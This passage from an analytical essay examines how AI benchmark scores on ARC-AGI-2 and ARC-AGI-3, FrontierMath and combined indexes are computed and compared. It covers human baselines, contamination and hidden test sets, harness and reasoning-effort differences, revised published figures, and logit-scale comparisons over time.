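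A model can therefore score below 1% even if it solved far more than 1% of the levels. Suppose a model completes only the first level of every six-level game, using three times as many actions as the baseline. It has completed a sixth of all levels, but its score is (1/9) × (1/21), or about 0.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score when the test came out, at 0.50%. It may have played quite differently from this imaginary model, but its score alone doesn't show whether it did.

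Higher scores are ambiguous too. A model that completes every level with only 25% more actions than the baseline scores 64%. A model that plays most games perfectly but cannot finish the others could get the same score, despite a serious gap in what it can learn. Readers need the number of completed levels as well as the score to tell the two models apart.

The foundation squares the ratio because a simple ratio would give half marks to a model that needed twice as many actions as a person, which it thought too generous. Counting actions also penalises a program that tries moves at random until something works. Both choices follow from Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning. But there is no theoretical reason to use an exponent of 2 rather than 1 or 3, and the exponent greatly affects how far below human level a slow but successful player seems.

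### Which people the human baseline describes

ARC-AGI-2's two human figures, an average score of 60% and 100% of tasks solved by at least two people, are compatible. If ten people try a task and each has a 60% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed 99.8% of the time. Even if each had a 30% chance, at least two would succeed on 85% of the tasks, and the foundation discarded tasks that fewer than two people solved. The 100% is therefore a very poor guide to how well any one person would do.

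The leaderboard's human figure for the older test, ARC-AGI-1, is 98%, which is the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. Someone who compared this with the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 could conclude that people found the newer test slightly easier, although it was designed to be harder.

Whether a model has beaten people can depend on whether their answers are pooled, and either comparison is legitimate. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which o4-mini solved 22% of a selection of problems, more than the average team's 19% but less than the 35% solved by all the teams combined.

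In ARC-AGI-3 the human baseline is part of the scoring formula, so the choice of people affects every model's score. At launch, the foundation had ten members of the public play each game for the first time and used the second-best performance as the baseline. According to The Decoder, the foundation excluded the best player to avoid relying on an exceptional run while still representing competent play. Critics objected that the second-best of ten players is hardly typical. A model that played exactly like a typical tester would have scored well below 100%, even though the foundation advertised the test as 100% solvable by humans.

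The foundation changed the rule on 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline is now the median player on each level, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. In at least one game, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to match, so the old baseline rewarded luck. Also, because no level could earn more than 100%, a player who missed the baseline on one level would score below 100% overall, even after easily beating it on all the others. The foundation says the changes raised both human and AI scores by only about half a percentage point.

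The new baseline is more representative, but it still leaves out everyone who failed. The foundation ranks the people who completed a level and uses the third-ranked result out of four or five. ARC Prize's published figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. The private games, which the foundation uses to score models, are harder.

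This 42% probably understates what people could do if they persisted. Testers had 90 minutes per session and earned $5 for each game they finished, so they had a reason to abandon a difficult game and try another. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, and many players who failed had completed most of the levels. Even so, 42% is far lower than "100%" suggests.

The online commenter momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measures to get a striking result. The complaint about the contrast is fair, because the human figure means that at least two people finished each game, however many actions they took, whereas the AI figure measures efficiency and gives no credit for unfinished levels. A model that finished a game clumsily would therefore lose most of its marks, although a person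 who played the same way would count in full.

momom2 goes too far in claiming that the score is nearly all-or-nothing, since a model that needs 25% more actions than the baseline still earns 64%. Nor would a different formula have made the models of March 2026 look good. Even without squaring, the imaginary model that finished only tutorial levels would have scored 1.6%. What is missing is an average score for people under the same formula, with failures counted as zero. The foundation has published step-by-step records of the 342 attempts, so anyone could calculate that average for the public games.

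## Keeping the test unseen by the models

ARC-AGI's designers want every puzzle to be new to whoever attempts it. Even if the questions, marking and human comparison are sound, a model's score can rise because these puzzles, or very similar ones, are no longer new to it.

### How scores rise without general improvement

A test is contaminated when its tasks or their answers are in a model's training data. This can happen without cheating. ARC Prize publishes some of its tasks in an open code repository, people discuss them in papers and on forums, and a company that gathers training text from the web will probably collect some of these pages. The model may then recall an answer without working out the rule behind the task. OpenAI suspected that GPT-5.2 had done this kind of recall when it solved bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified that auditors had judged almost impossible.

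A company can also remove every test task from its training data and still train on thousands of similar ones. This is easy with ARC puzzles, because a program can generate unlimited new grids and rules in the same format. The training makes the model better at coloured-grid puzzles. It may also help somewhat with other problems, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

The last cause is selecting the luckiest of several results. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of solving each of 120 puzzles. The versions will average about 50%, but the best of the ten will typically score about 57%, and the best of a hundred about 61%. If the company publishes only the best result, it reports a gain of 7 or 11 points that would vanish on a new set of puzzles. On LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer, some companies could privately test several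 versions of a model before choosing which one to release.

ARC Prize limits this kind of selection by telling companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool and by scoring a single run. But it often tests a model at several reasoning levels, so quoting only the model's best result reintroduces a little of that selection.

### Goodhart's law and the single target

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Puzzle scores may track wider ability while nobody cares about them, then stop tracking it once a leaderboard record makes headlines.

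Relying on one benchmark makes this worse. Suppose special training by a company adds 30 points to a model's score on one puzzle test and does nothing else. Someone who follows only that test sees the full gain, but a plain average of 59 benchmarks including it rises by only about half a point. To raise the average much, the company would have to train for dozens of different tests, and the resulting model would be closer to generally capable.

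A company can still target a popular index that combines many tests. If many of those tests share a format, practice with that format may raise scores on all of them.

To discourage training for the test, ARC Prize generally requires companies on its verified leaderboard to earn more than $10 million a month from their models. The theory is that a company with many paying customers needs a model that is good at more than puzzles. This should keep out systems built purely for the test, but it does less to stop a large company from devoting a small part of its training to puzzles, since its customers would hardly notice.

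### Who sees which tasks

The foundation's main defence is secrecy. It divides its tasks into three sets:

| Set | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research, practice and development |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the companies whose servers run the models during a test | Verified leaderboard |
| Private | A small number of trusted people | Final ranking in the ARC Prize competition |

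Only results on hidden tasks count as ARC Prize Verified scores. Companies may publish their own results on the public set, but a high score there could come from memory.

The semi-private set exists because the leading companies don't hand over their models. A model such as GPT-6 Astra runs on its owner's computers, so the foundation has to send the puzzles there. Each request contains an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle's example grids and new input grid. The foundation keeps the official answers, but the model produces its answers on the company's machines, and at a score of 95% nearly all of them are right. A company that kept the records would have most of the test and a mostly correct answer key.

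In the competition, entrants submit their programs and the organisers run them without internet access, so the entrants never see the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* calls the private set "theoretically free from leakage", a phrase the foundation does not use for the semi-private set.

ARC Prize requires companies to agree to zero data retention, meaning they don't keep what it sends them. It also keeps web search off, because a model might put part of a puzzle into a search query. The foundation admits that some leakage is still possible over time, which is partly why it releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. It can remove results and ban a company that breaks the rules, but outsiders can't inspect a company's servers, so the arrangement depends heavily on trust.

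The foundation also takes donations from AI companies. It discloses them and says donors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over testing.

### The dispute over testing Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 these rules kept a leading model, Claude Fable 5, off the leaderboard. Anthropic's terms for the model required data retention, but the foundation requires that companies retain no data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under those terms. The foundation said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

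If Fable 5 was the best model at these puzzles, the foundation's refusal to test it left the published frontier score too low, and followers of the leaderboard would have underestimated progress. But running the test could have compromised every later comparison between Anthropic and companies that had deleted the tasks. The foundation's choice seems right, because readers can tell when a score is missing but not when a test has leaked.

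An ARC-AGI-2 score for Fable 5 later appeared in OpenAI's launch table for Astra. Readers of such a score should check who ran the test and whether it used public or hidden tasks. Results from the public and semi-private sets are both called ARC-AGI-2 scores, but only the semi-private set is protected against memorised answers.

### Signs of practice on ARC puzzles

A hidden set stops a model from recalling the answers, but it doesn't make the puzzles unfamiliar. The clearest sign of this came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gives models each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, which its website shows as colours, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Gemini used the correct colours in its reasoning, even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

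The pairing of digits and colours is arbitrary, so Gemini couldn't have worked it out from the grids and must have learned it from ARC material in its training data. This shows that the model recognised what kind of test it was taking, which shouldn't happen in a test of how models handle unfamiliar problems. It doesn't show that Gemini had seen any semi-private task, because the public tasks use the same colours.

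Small systems built for the ARC competitions provide a different kind of evidence, since nobody claims they are generally capable. NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, won in 2025 with a score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private set. The team generated many artificial puzzles and trained a fairly small language model on them. The system also trained briefly on the examples in each test puzzle before answering it. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes competition entries as "purpose-built" and gives their computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

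Months earlier, o3 had scored about 3% at its medium setting. NVARC's program and o3 were tested on different hidden sets, so the comparison is approximate, but that difference can't explain a gap this large. Anyone judging by the score alone would have concluded that NVARC's program was much closer to AGI than o3, although o3 could also write software, answer chemistry questions and hold a conversation. An even smaller system, which won the competition's prize for best paper, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), while large language models have billions.

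Chollet's definition rewards efficient learning, but it also takes account of what a system knew beforehand. These systems are cheap to run, but their developers had given them a great deal of practice with ARC's own kind of puzzle, which weakens any defence of ARC-AGI on the grounds that they learned efficiently. The foundation puts competition entries in a separate category, so readers needn't mistake them for general models. But no label marks the result when a large company gives a general model the same sort of practice.

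This is a stronger objection to Bouchard's claim that the leaderboard measures progress than to the claim that failure rules out AGI. Practice can raise a system's score above what its general ability would earn, but that gives no reason to think a generally intelligent system would fail.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The company that pays for a benchmark may see much more of it than its rivals. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the test. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding.

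A company that can see the problems has an advantage even if it agrees not to train on them. Its researchers can learn which branches of mathematics appear most often and what form the answers take. They can also use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which introduces the selection effect again.

As a safeguard, Epoch withholds the solutions to a held-out set of problems from OpenAI. If a model had memorised the solutions that OpenAI could see, it should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro instead scored 25% on the problems to which OpenAI had full access and 55% on the held-out ones. The difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the suspicion that the model had memorised answers.

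Comparing scores on the held-out problems with scores on the others can't rule out that a company gained an advantage by training on similar mathematics. All the problems come from the same project and resemble each other, so such training would raise scores on both groups. ARC's semi-private set has the same limitation.

### Artificial Analysis moves to private questions

Makers of combined indexes have also begun to rely more on private test material. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers in its index to 40%, and said this was partly to prevent gaming. Version 5, released on 28 October, raised the share to 60%, according to the Chinese news report *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (IT之家, 2026).

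Some tests keep only their answers secret. For example, Artificial Analysis counts the solutions to CritPt, a test of physics reasoning, as held out. This prevents a model from memorising the official solutions, but a company that had the questions could still practise on them or work out its own answers.

Claude Fable 5.1 led the September version (4.2), with GPT-6 Astra second, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads the October version (5) with 58 points. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 between the two versions, so we can't infer from the change in leader whether Fable 5.1's earlier score was inflated.

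A larger shift was the wider gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. IT之家 reports that the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, though its maker had promised its weights but not yet released them. The best models available for download scored 32, which is 26 points behind the leader.

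IT之家 concludes that private questions removed gains that came from optimising for public ones, which may be right, but its own figures don't fit it well. It found the most obvious gaps on HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 academic questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets scientific tasks on a computer. Neither is among the private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the index, so that difference accounts for about 3 of the 12 points.

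The version history from Artificial Analysis suggests many other explanations. Version 5 removed four tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and added three. It also replaced CritPt with a harder selection of problems and changed the weights. A model weak at scientific computing would have dropped even if no company had trained on a public question. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of language-model designs, stores the scores from the old and new versions separately and warns that a difference between them may reflect a change in the tests as well as in the models.

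Finding evidence of contamination would require comparing the same models on public and private questions of the same type and difficulty. If a model fell behind the others only on the private questions, that would be reason to suspect contamination.

### Checks an outsider can run

Someone with access to a model can begin to check for memorised answers by giving it fresh variants of public tasks. In the puzzle where shapes take the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes, they can rotate the grids, swap the colours or replace the digits with letters. The rule stays the same, so the model should still succeed if it found the rule, but not if it only recalled the finished grid.

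Swapping colours won't expose a system that has trained on similar puzzles, because developers of ARC solvers routinely train on recoloured and rotated copies. A harder variant changes the rule itself, for example by matching shapes to rectangles with the same number of corners. *PotARCin* takes a similar approach, examining whether models can reuse the rules they appear to have learned. Whoever writes the variants should also test them on people, since a model may fail one simply because it is harder than the original.

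An outsider who can't run the model can compare its public and semi-private scores. ARC Prize publishes detailed results for the public tasks and uses the gap between the two scores when it verifies outside submissions. The expected gap varies by test. In ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier, so the public score should be higher, by up to 10 points. In ARC-AGI-2, the two scores should be within 3 points of each other. In ARC-AGI-3, the public games are harder, so the semi-private score should be higher, by up to 15 points.

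The direction of the gap matters as well as its size. The foundation's 15-point limit applies to the absolute difference, so a model that scored 12 points higher on ARC-AGI-3's public games than on the hidden ones would be within it. The higher public score would still suggest practice on the public games.

Small gaps between a model's public and semi-private scores mean little, because each ARC-AGI-2 set has only 120 tasks. A system with a 50% chance of solving each task would show a gap of more than 3 points about 65% of the time, even if it had seen none of the tasks before. The foundation also watches for a gap that narrows over time, since this may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also narrows when a model solves nearly everything in both sets, as the best models now do.

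Neither check reveals much about training on look-alike tasks. The best evidence for that is a new test that the company couldn't have prepared for. For example, Anthropic didn't explain why Claude Opus 5 scored higher than its Fable-class models on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, and could have trained it on similar games by rewarding exploration and the discovery of rules, without access to any of the actual tasks.

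Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. This was a statistical tie with Fable 5 and the open-weight model Kimi K3. If Opus 5 had become much better at unfamiliar games in general, we would expect it to have pulled ahead there too. The tie suggests that part of its gain was specific to ARC-AGI-3, though a real but modest improvement could also be too small for Witness to detect. Results on several new tests by independent designers would better show which explanation is right than another run on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games.

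## Testing every model under the same conditions

Even when two models play the same hidden games, one may keep its earlier reasoning while the other loses it, or one may have a far larger budget. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, show how much such differences can matter. The foundation ran Astra on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

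### What each harness keeps between requests

A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes many moves, and the harness sends the model a new request for each one. The model retains nothing between requests, so its only information about the game so far is what the harness includes in the current request.

The Standard harness runs every model the same way. Its short prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that it should win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model can leave notes for itself. The model also reasons privately before replying. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness in use that July discarded this reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

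The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's company. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. When a conversation grows too long, it replaces the older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Without these features, a model is like someone playing chess by post who sees only a list of recent moves and a few notes before each turn, and doesn't remember the plan behind them.

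ARC Prize published scores and total costs for Astra at each effort level. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

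The two figures that people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differ in both effort and harness. Scores from the two harnesses differ by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and by 60 at medium effort, so adding a fixed number of points can't convert a score from one harness to the other.

Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the Standard harness but barely affected them with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". The adapter's highest score, 99.9%, is only 1.3 points above its score at maximum effort. That difference is less than the value of one complete game out of 55, and the foundation runs each test only once, so it could easily be due to chance.

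### Why more effort cost less

Extra reasoning normally raises the cost of solving a puzzle that needs a single answer. The cost of a game depends on both the number of moves and the cost of each one, because every move requires another request. Suppose a model costs $1 per move at medium effort and takes 300 moves to finish a game. At maximum effort, it costs $1.50 per move but needs only 100 moves. The total cost falls from $300 to $150, even though each move costs more.

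Astra solved games in fewer moves when it reasoned more, so with the Standard harness its medium-effort run cost 84% more than its maximum-effort run. The medium-effort run also scored 24 points lower. Keeping the earlier reasoning saved money too, because the model didn't have to work out the game again at every turn. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that companies charge for) and were about 3.66 times as fast, according to TNW.

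All eight runs in the table cost more than $10,000, the most that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for a single run. The notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also limit the display to systems that cost less than that. If ARC Prize held earlier models to the limit but made an exception for Astra, the comparison would favour Astra. Readers should therefore check what each run actually cost rather than rely on the stated limit.

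### Comparing Astra with its predecessor

Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That reduces the gap from 92 points to 55, which is still a very large improvement.

A second fair comparison would use Sol's score with the adapter on the same hidden games. The closest available evidence is OpenAI's own test on the 25 public games in July 2026. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction. With both settings on, it also produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records of human play that the average human tester would score 48%, so the two settings raised Sol from about a quarter of the average human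 score to about four-fifths.

These results make it likely that Sol would have scored well above 7.8% on the hidden games with the same settings, but they don't establish how far above, because the public and hidden games differ in difficulty. The foundation's testing policy describes the public games as harder, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden ones that way. Sol's scores with the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, fit the paper better.

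The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI's staff ran Sol on public games with OpenAI's preferred settings, while the foundation tested Opus 5 on hidden games with the official harness. The 8-point difference could disappear or reverse if both models took the same test. According to TNW, Nvidia has since built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, so a better harness can also greatly improve Opus 5's results.

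### For and against a common harness

If every model gets the same prompt, memory and tools, differences between their scores are more likely to come from the models themselves. If each company used its own harness, the score would partly measure its engineers' skill. A plain harness also exposes weaknesses that clever engineering could conceal. The foundation compares its official test to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time, with no briefing or outside help.

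OpenAI's main reply is that customers don't use its models in this way. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, and it uses both memory settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. A company deciding whether to buy the model would learn more from a test with those settings.

The human baseline also supports OpenAI's position. The people who played ARC-AGI-3 remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next. A harness that discards a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage that those players didn't have, and the notes only partly make up for it. This weakens the comparison between the model and a person with no prior training.

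A common harness may not treat models equally. According to The Decoder, one point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, Claude would have had more features available even under identical rules.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's case. He would still exclude harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he would allow general settings that a company didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He acknowledged that companies with different settings might not compete on equal terms, but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

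The foundation now reports results from the two harnesses separately, which seems right because they suit different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models or following their progress, as long as the harness itself doesn't change. The Provider Adapter harness is better for finding out what customers can get from a model today. A graph that takes each company's best result from either column isn't suited to either purpose.

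### A harness built for the games

The foundation has good reason to exclude harnesses made for its benchmark. It released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made. The program cannot learn a new game and would score zero on any game without a recording.

A test with researchers at Duke University produced a less extreme case. Their harness let a model write and run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves instead of rereading the whole record each time. The foundation had asked for general harnesses but gave the builders only three public games. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the builders hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways.

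Neither game was among the three that *ARC-AGI-3* lists as the builders' targets, although The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the first as known and the second as unfamiliar. By that list, the harness helped enormously with one new game and not at all with another, so its benefits were very uneven. This doesn't establish the paper's stronger conclusion that success with such harnesses fails to carry over to unseen games. The 97.1% score does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid moves, so an inability to do either doesn't explain its 0% on TR87 without the harness.

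Retained reasoning and compaction differ from Duke's harness mainly in their origin. OpenAI uses them for conversations and programming jobs of all kinds. They preserve what the model works out for itself and contain no strategy for ARC's games. Astra's 99.9% is also an average over 55 hidden games, whereas the 97.1% comes from a single public one.

The distinction is less clear than Chollet's rule suggests. Code that searches a long history could be useful well beyond ARC-AGI-3, yet OpenAI publicised its two settings after studying why Sol did badly on that test. A better check is to use the same harness, unchanged, on tasks its builders never had in mind. What counts as part of the model also changes over time. Asking a model to reason step by step began as a technique applied from outside the model, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

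### When published figures change

A score can also change because the company reports a different run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that OpenAI had altered several figures after publishing it. The ARC-AGI-3 figure had changed before publication, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live post. OpenAI may have replaced one result with a better one, since ARC Prize's table lists Astra at 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI's post does state that scores are the maximum at any effort.

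Some of the other changes were larger. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, OpenAI changed its figure for Claude Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's figure stayed at 97.6%, so its lead grew from about 10 points to 20 and then shrank to 15, although neither model had changed. On a cybersecurity test, OpenAI raised Sol's score from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Forlini that the higher result came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

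OpenAI said it revised the scores to give its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. But a 10-point change on FrontierMath is larger than that. The revisions didn't all favour Astra, since two Anthropic models gained on a healthcare test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, found late changes unsurprising and suggested that companies explain what they changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether a company corrected an error or chose a more flattering run.

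ARC Prize's own figures had a smaller discrepancy. Chollet gave Astra's score with the Standard harness as 66% in a social media post, but the foundation's table lists 62.7%. The table is the better source because it includes the effort level and the cost.

### The two versions of o3

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 75.7% when it generated 6 candidate answers per task, and 87.5% when it generated 1,024, using about 172 times as much computing power. Both runs could submit only two answers per task, so a reader who knew only that limit would have missed most of the difference between them.

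The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, while the preview had scored 87.5% four months earlier. The released model was a different version and ran with far less computing power. How much each difference contributed to the drop can't be determined from these scores alone. Plotting both models as "o3" would make it look as if a single model had become much worse.

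ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at high effort, but the model failed to respond or timed out on most tasks. The foundation left these results off the leaderboard. Its usual rule for incomplete results is to count every missing answer as wrong, which could have made high effort look worse than low effort for purely technical reasons. There was also no reliable high-effort score to compare with the 3% on ARC-AGI-2 that Bouchard quoted.

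### What a published score must state

Before anyone plots a score on the same graph as others, its publisher should state:

- the exact version of the model, and whether customers can use that version at the same reasoning level;
- the version of the benchmark, the number of tasks, and whether they were public or hidden;
- the harness, including its prompt and tools, what it keeps between requests, who built it, and which tasks they used while building it;
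- the reasoning effort, with the results for every level tested if the score is the best of several;
- the number of candidate answers generated for each task, the number submitted, and whether the score comes from one run or an average;
- any limits on spending, time or moves, and how the scoring treated tasks that the model didn't finish;
- the total cost, and whether it is based on the prices that customers pay;
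- who ran the test and when, with an explanation of any later change to the figure.

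## Comparing scores from different years

A graph of scores can mislead about the pace of AI progress even if every model took the same test under the same conditions. Scores usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and this can happen even when the models improve at a constant rate.

### Why steady progress looks uneven

Suppose a test has 100 puzzles, of which 5 are very easy, 20 easy, 50 medium, 20 hard and 5 very hard. Models improve steadily and master one more group each year, so the best score goes from 5% to 25%, 75%, 95% and finally 100%. Someone who saw only the scores would report a breakthrough in the third year and a slowdown after it, though neither happened.

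Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores generally follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against time or computing power, and their combined scale assumes this shape.

The steep part is short if the tasks are all about equally hard, and long if their difficulty varies widely. The table applies the formula behind the index to three invented tests, for a model family whose ability rises by one unit every six months. (The tests have difficulties of 0, 3 and 3, and slopes of 1, 0.6 and 4.)

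| Months | Ability | Easy test | Hard test, varied tasks | Hard test, similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 14% | 0% |
| 6 | 1 | 73% | 23% | 0% |
| 12 | 2 | 88% | 35% | 2% |
| 18 | 3 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 | 4 | 98% | 65% | 98% |

Progress seems to be running out on the easy test and fairly steady on the varied one. On the last test, scores barely change for a year, then models go from failing to near-perfect scores within another year. Epoch AI therefore expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly, while those with shallower curves can distinguish models over a wider range of ability.

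### The record of ARC-AGI-2

Logits are a common way to correct for the S-shape. As in METR's curve, a logit compares a score with its shortfall from 100%, so 95% becomes ln(95/5), or about 2.9. These are leading scores on ARC-AGI-2 since Bouchard's post:

| Date | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.5 |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 1.7 |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 2.5 |
| September 2026 | 95.0% | 2.9 |

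The last figure, which is OpenAI's own, is only 2.5 points above July's, a gain that would barely show on a graph of percentages. In logits the gain is 0.43, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 61%, so 2.5 points near the top of the scale are equivalent to about 11 points in the middle. The gain is larger in logits because failures fell by a third, from 7.5% of the puzzles to 5%.

Converting scores to logits also makes jumps in the middle of the scale look smaller. IntuitionLabs lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 17.6% and its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, at 52.9%. That gain is 14 times the gain from July to September 2026 when measured in percentage points, but less than four times when measured in logits.

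Even in logits, the leading score rose unevenly, by about 0.58 a month up to February 2026 and by about 0.18 a month from then until September. Models' improvement at these puzzles may really have slowed. Or the early rise may have been unusually fast because companies had begun training on material like ARC's, as Gemini's knowledge of the colour code suggests. The logit scale may also be a poor fit for this test.

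The scale assumes that a perfect score is attainable. Suppose 3% of the puzzles had faulty answers, so no model could score above 97% by answering correctly. Measured from 97% instead of 100%, the step from July to September becomes 0.84 logits, almost double. Ho and colleagues also mention that guessing raises the bottom of the scale. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns about 25%, so a score of 26% is almost the lowest possible level of ability.

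Comparing scores in logits also assumes that task difficulty follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. If ARC-AGI-2 has a handful of puzzles that are far harder than the rest, scores will stall near the top, even in logits, while ability keeps growing. We can't determine from total scores alone whether the benchmark has such puzzles.

Finally, logits magnify chance differences as much as real progress. The difference between 92.5% and 95.0% is three puzzles out of 120. On a test of this size, the standard error is 0.18 logits at a score of 50% but 0.42 at 95%, about as large as the gain from July to September. A perfect score has no logit, because the shortfall is zero. Logits are therefore useful for judging whether a small gain near the top might matter, but they can't establish that it was real.

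### Four hard tests and one set of leading models

Journalists and forecasters have used all four tests below as evidence of how fast AI is advancing. The early FrontierMath score comes from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). The Humanity's Last Exam scores cover only the questions without pictures.

| Test | Early score | Later score | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
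|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) | 93 | 6.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) | 92 | 6.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 62 | 5.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 13.4% (2025) | 61.4% (2026) | 48 | 2.3 |

The periods don't match exactly, and Epoch AI corrected the FrontierMath problems partway through, so small differences in the table mean nothing. The large differences still give incompatible pictures of progress. Humanity's Last Exam suggests solid but unfinished progress, with more than a third of the questions still unanswered or answered wrongly. On FrontierMath's hardest problems, models went from failing almost all of them to solving almost all of them in little more than a year. On ARC-AGI-3, models made most of the same gain in six months.

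Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose very unevenly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both lower than the 0.50% of the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone following the leaderboard that spring would have concluded that progress had stopped. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, which The Decoder pointed out was nearly four times as high.

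Part of the reason may be that a game requires several abilities at once. ARC Prize lists four: exploring, building a model of how the game works, finding the goal, and planning. Suppose a player needs all four to finish a level and has the same chance of success at each. If that chance is 50%, the player finishes about 6% of levels. At 80% the figure is 41%, and at 95% it is 81%. So the underlying abilities could improve for a long time before the score moved much.

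The foundation's analysis of the two spring models fits this account. The models often identified which action had changed the screen but couldn't turn that into a rule for the whole game. Sometimes they finished a level without learning how the game worked. Such partial progress earns few or no marks.

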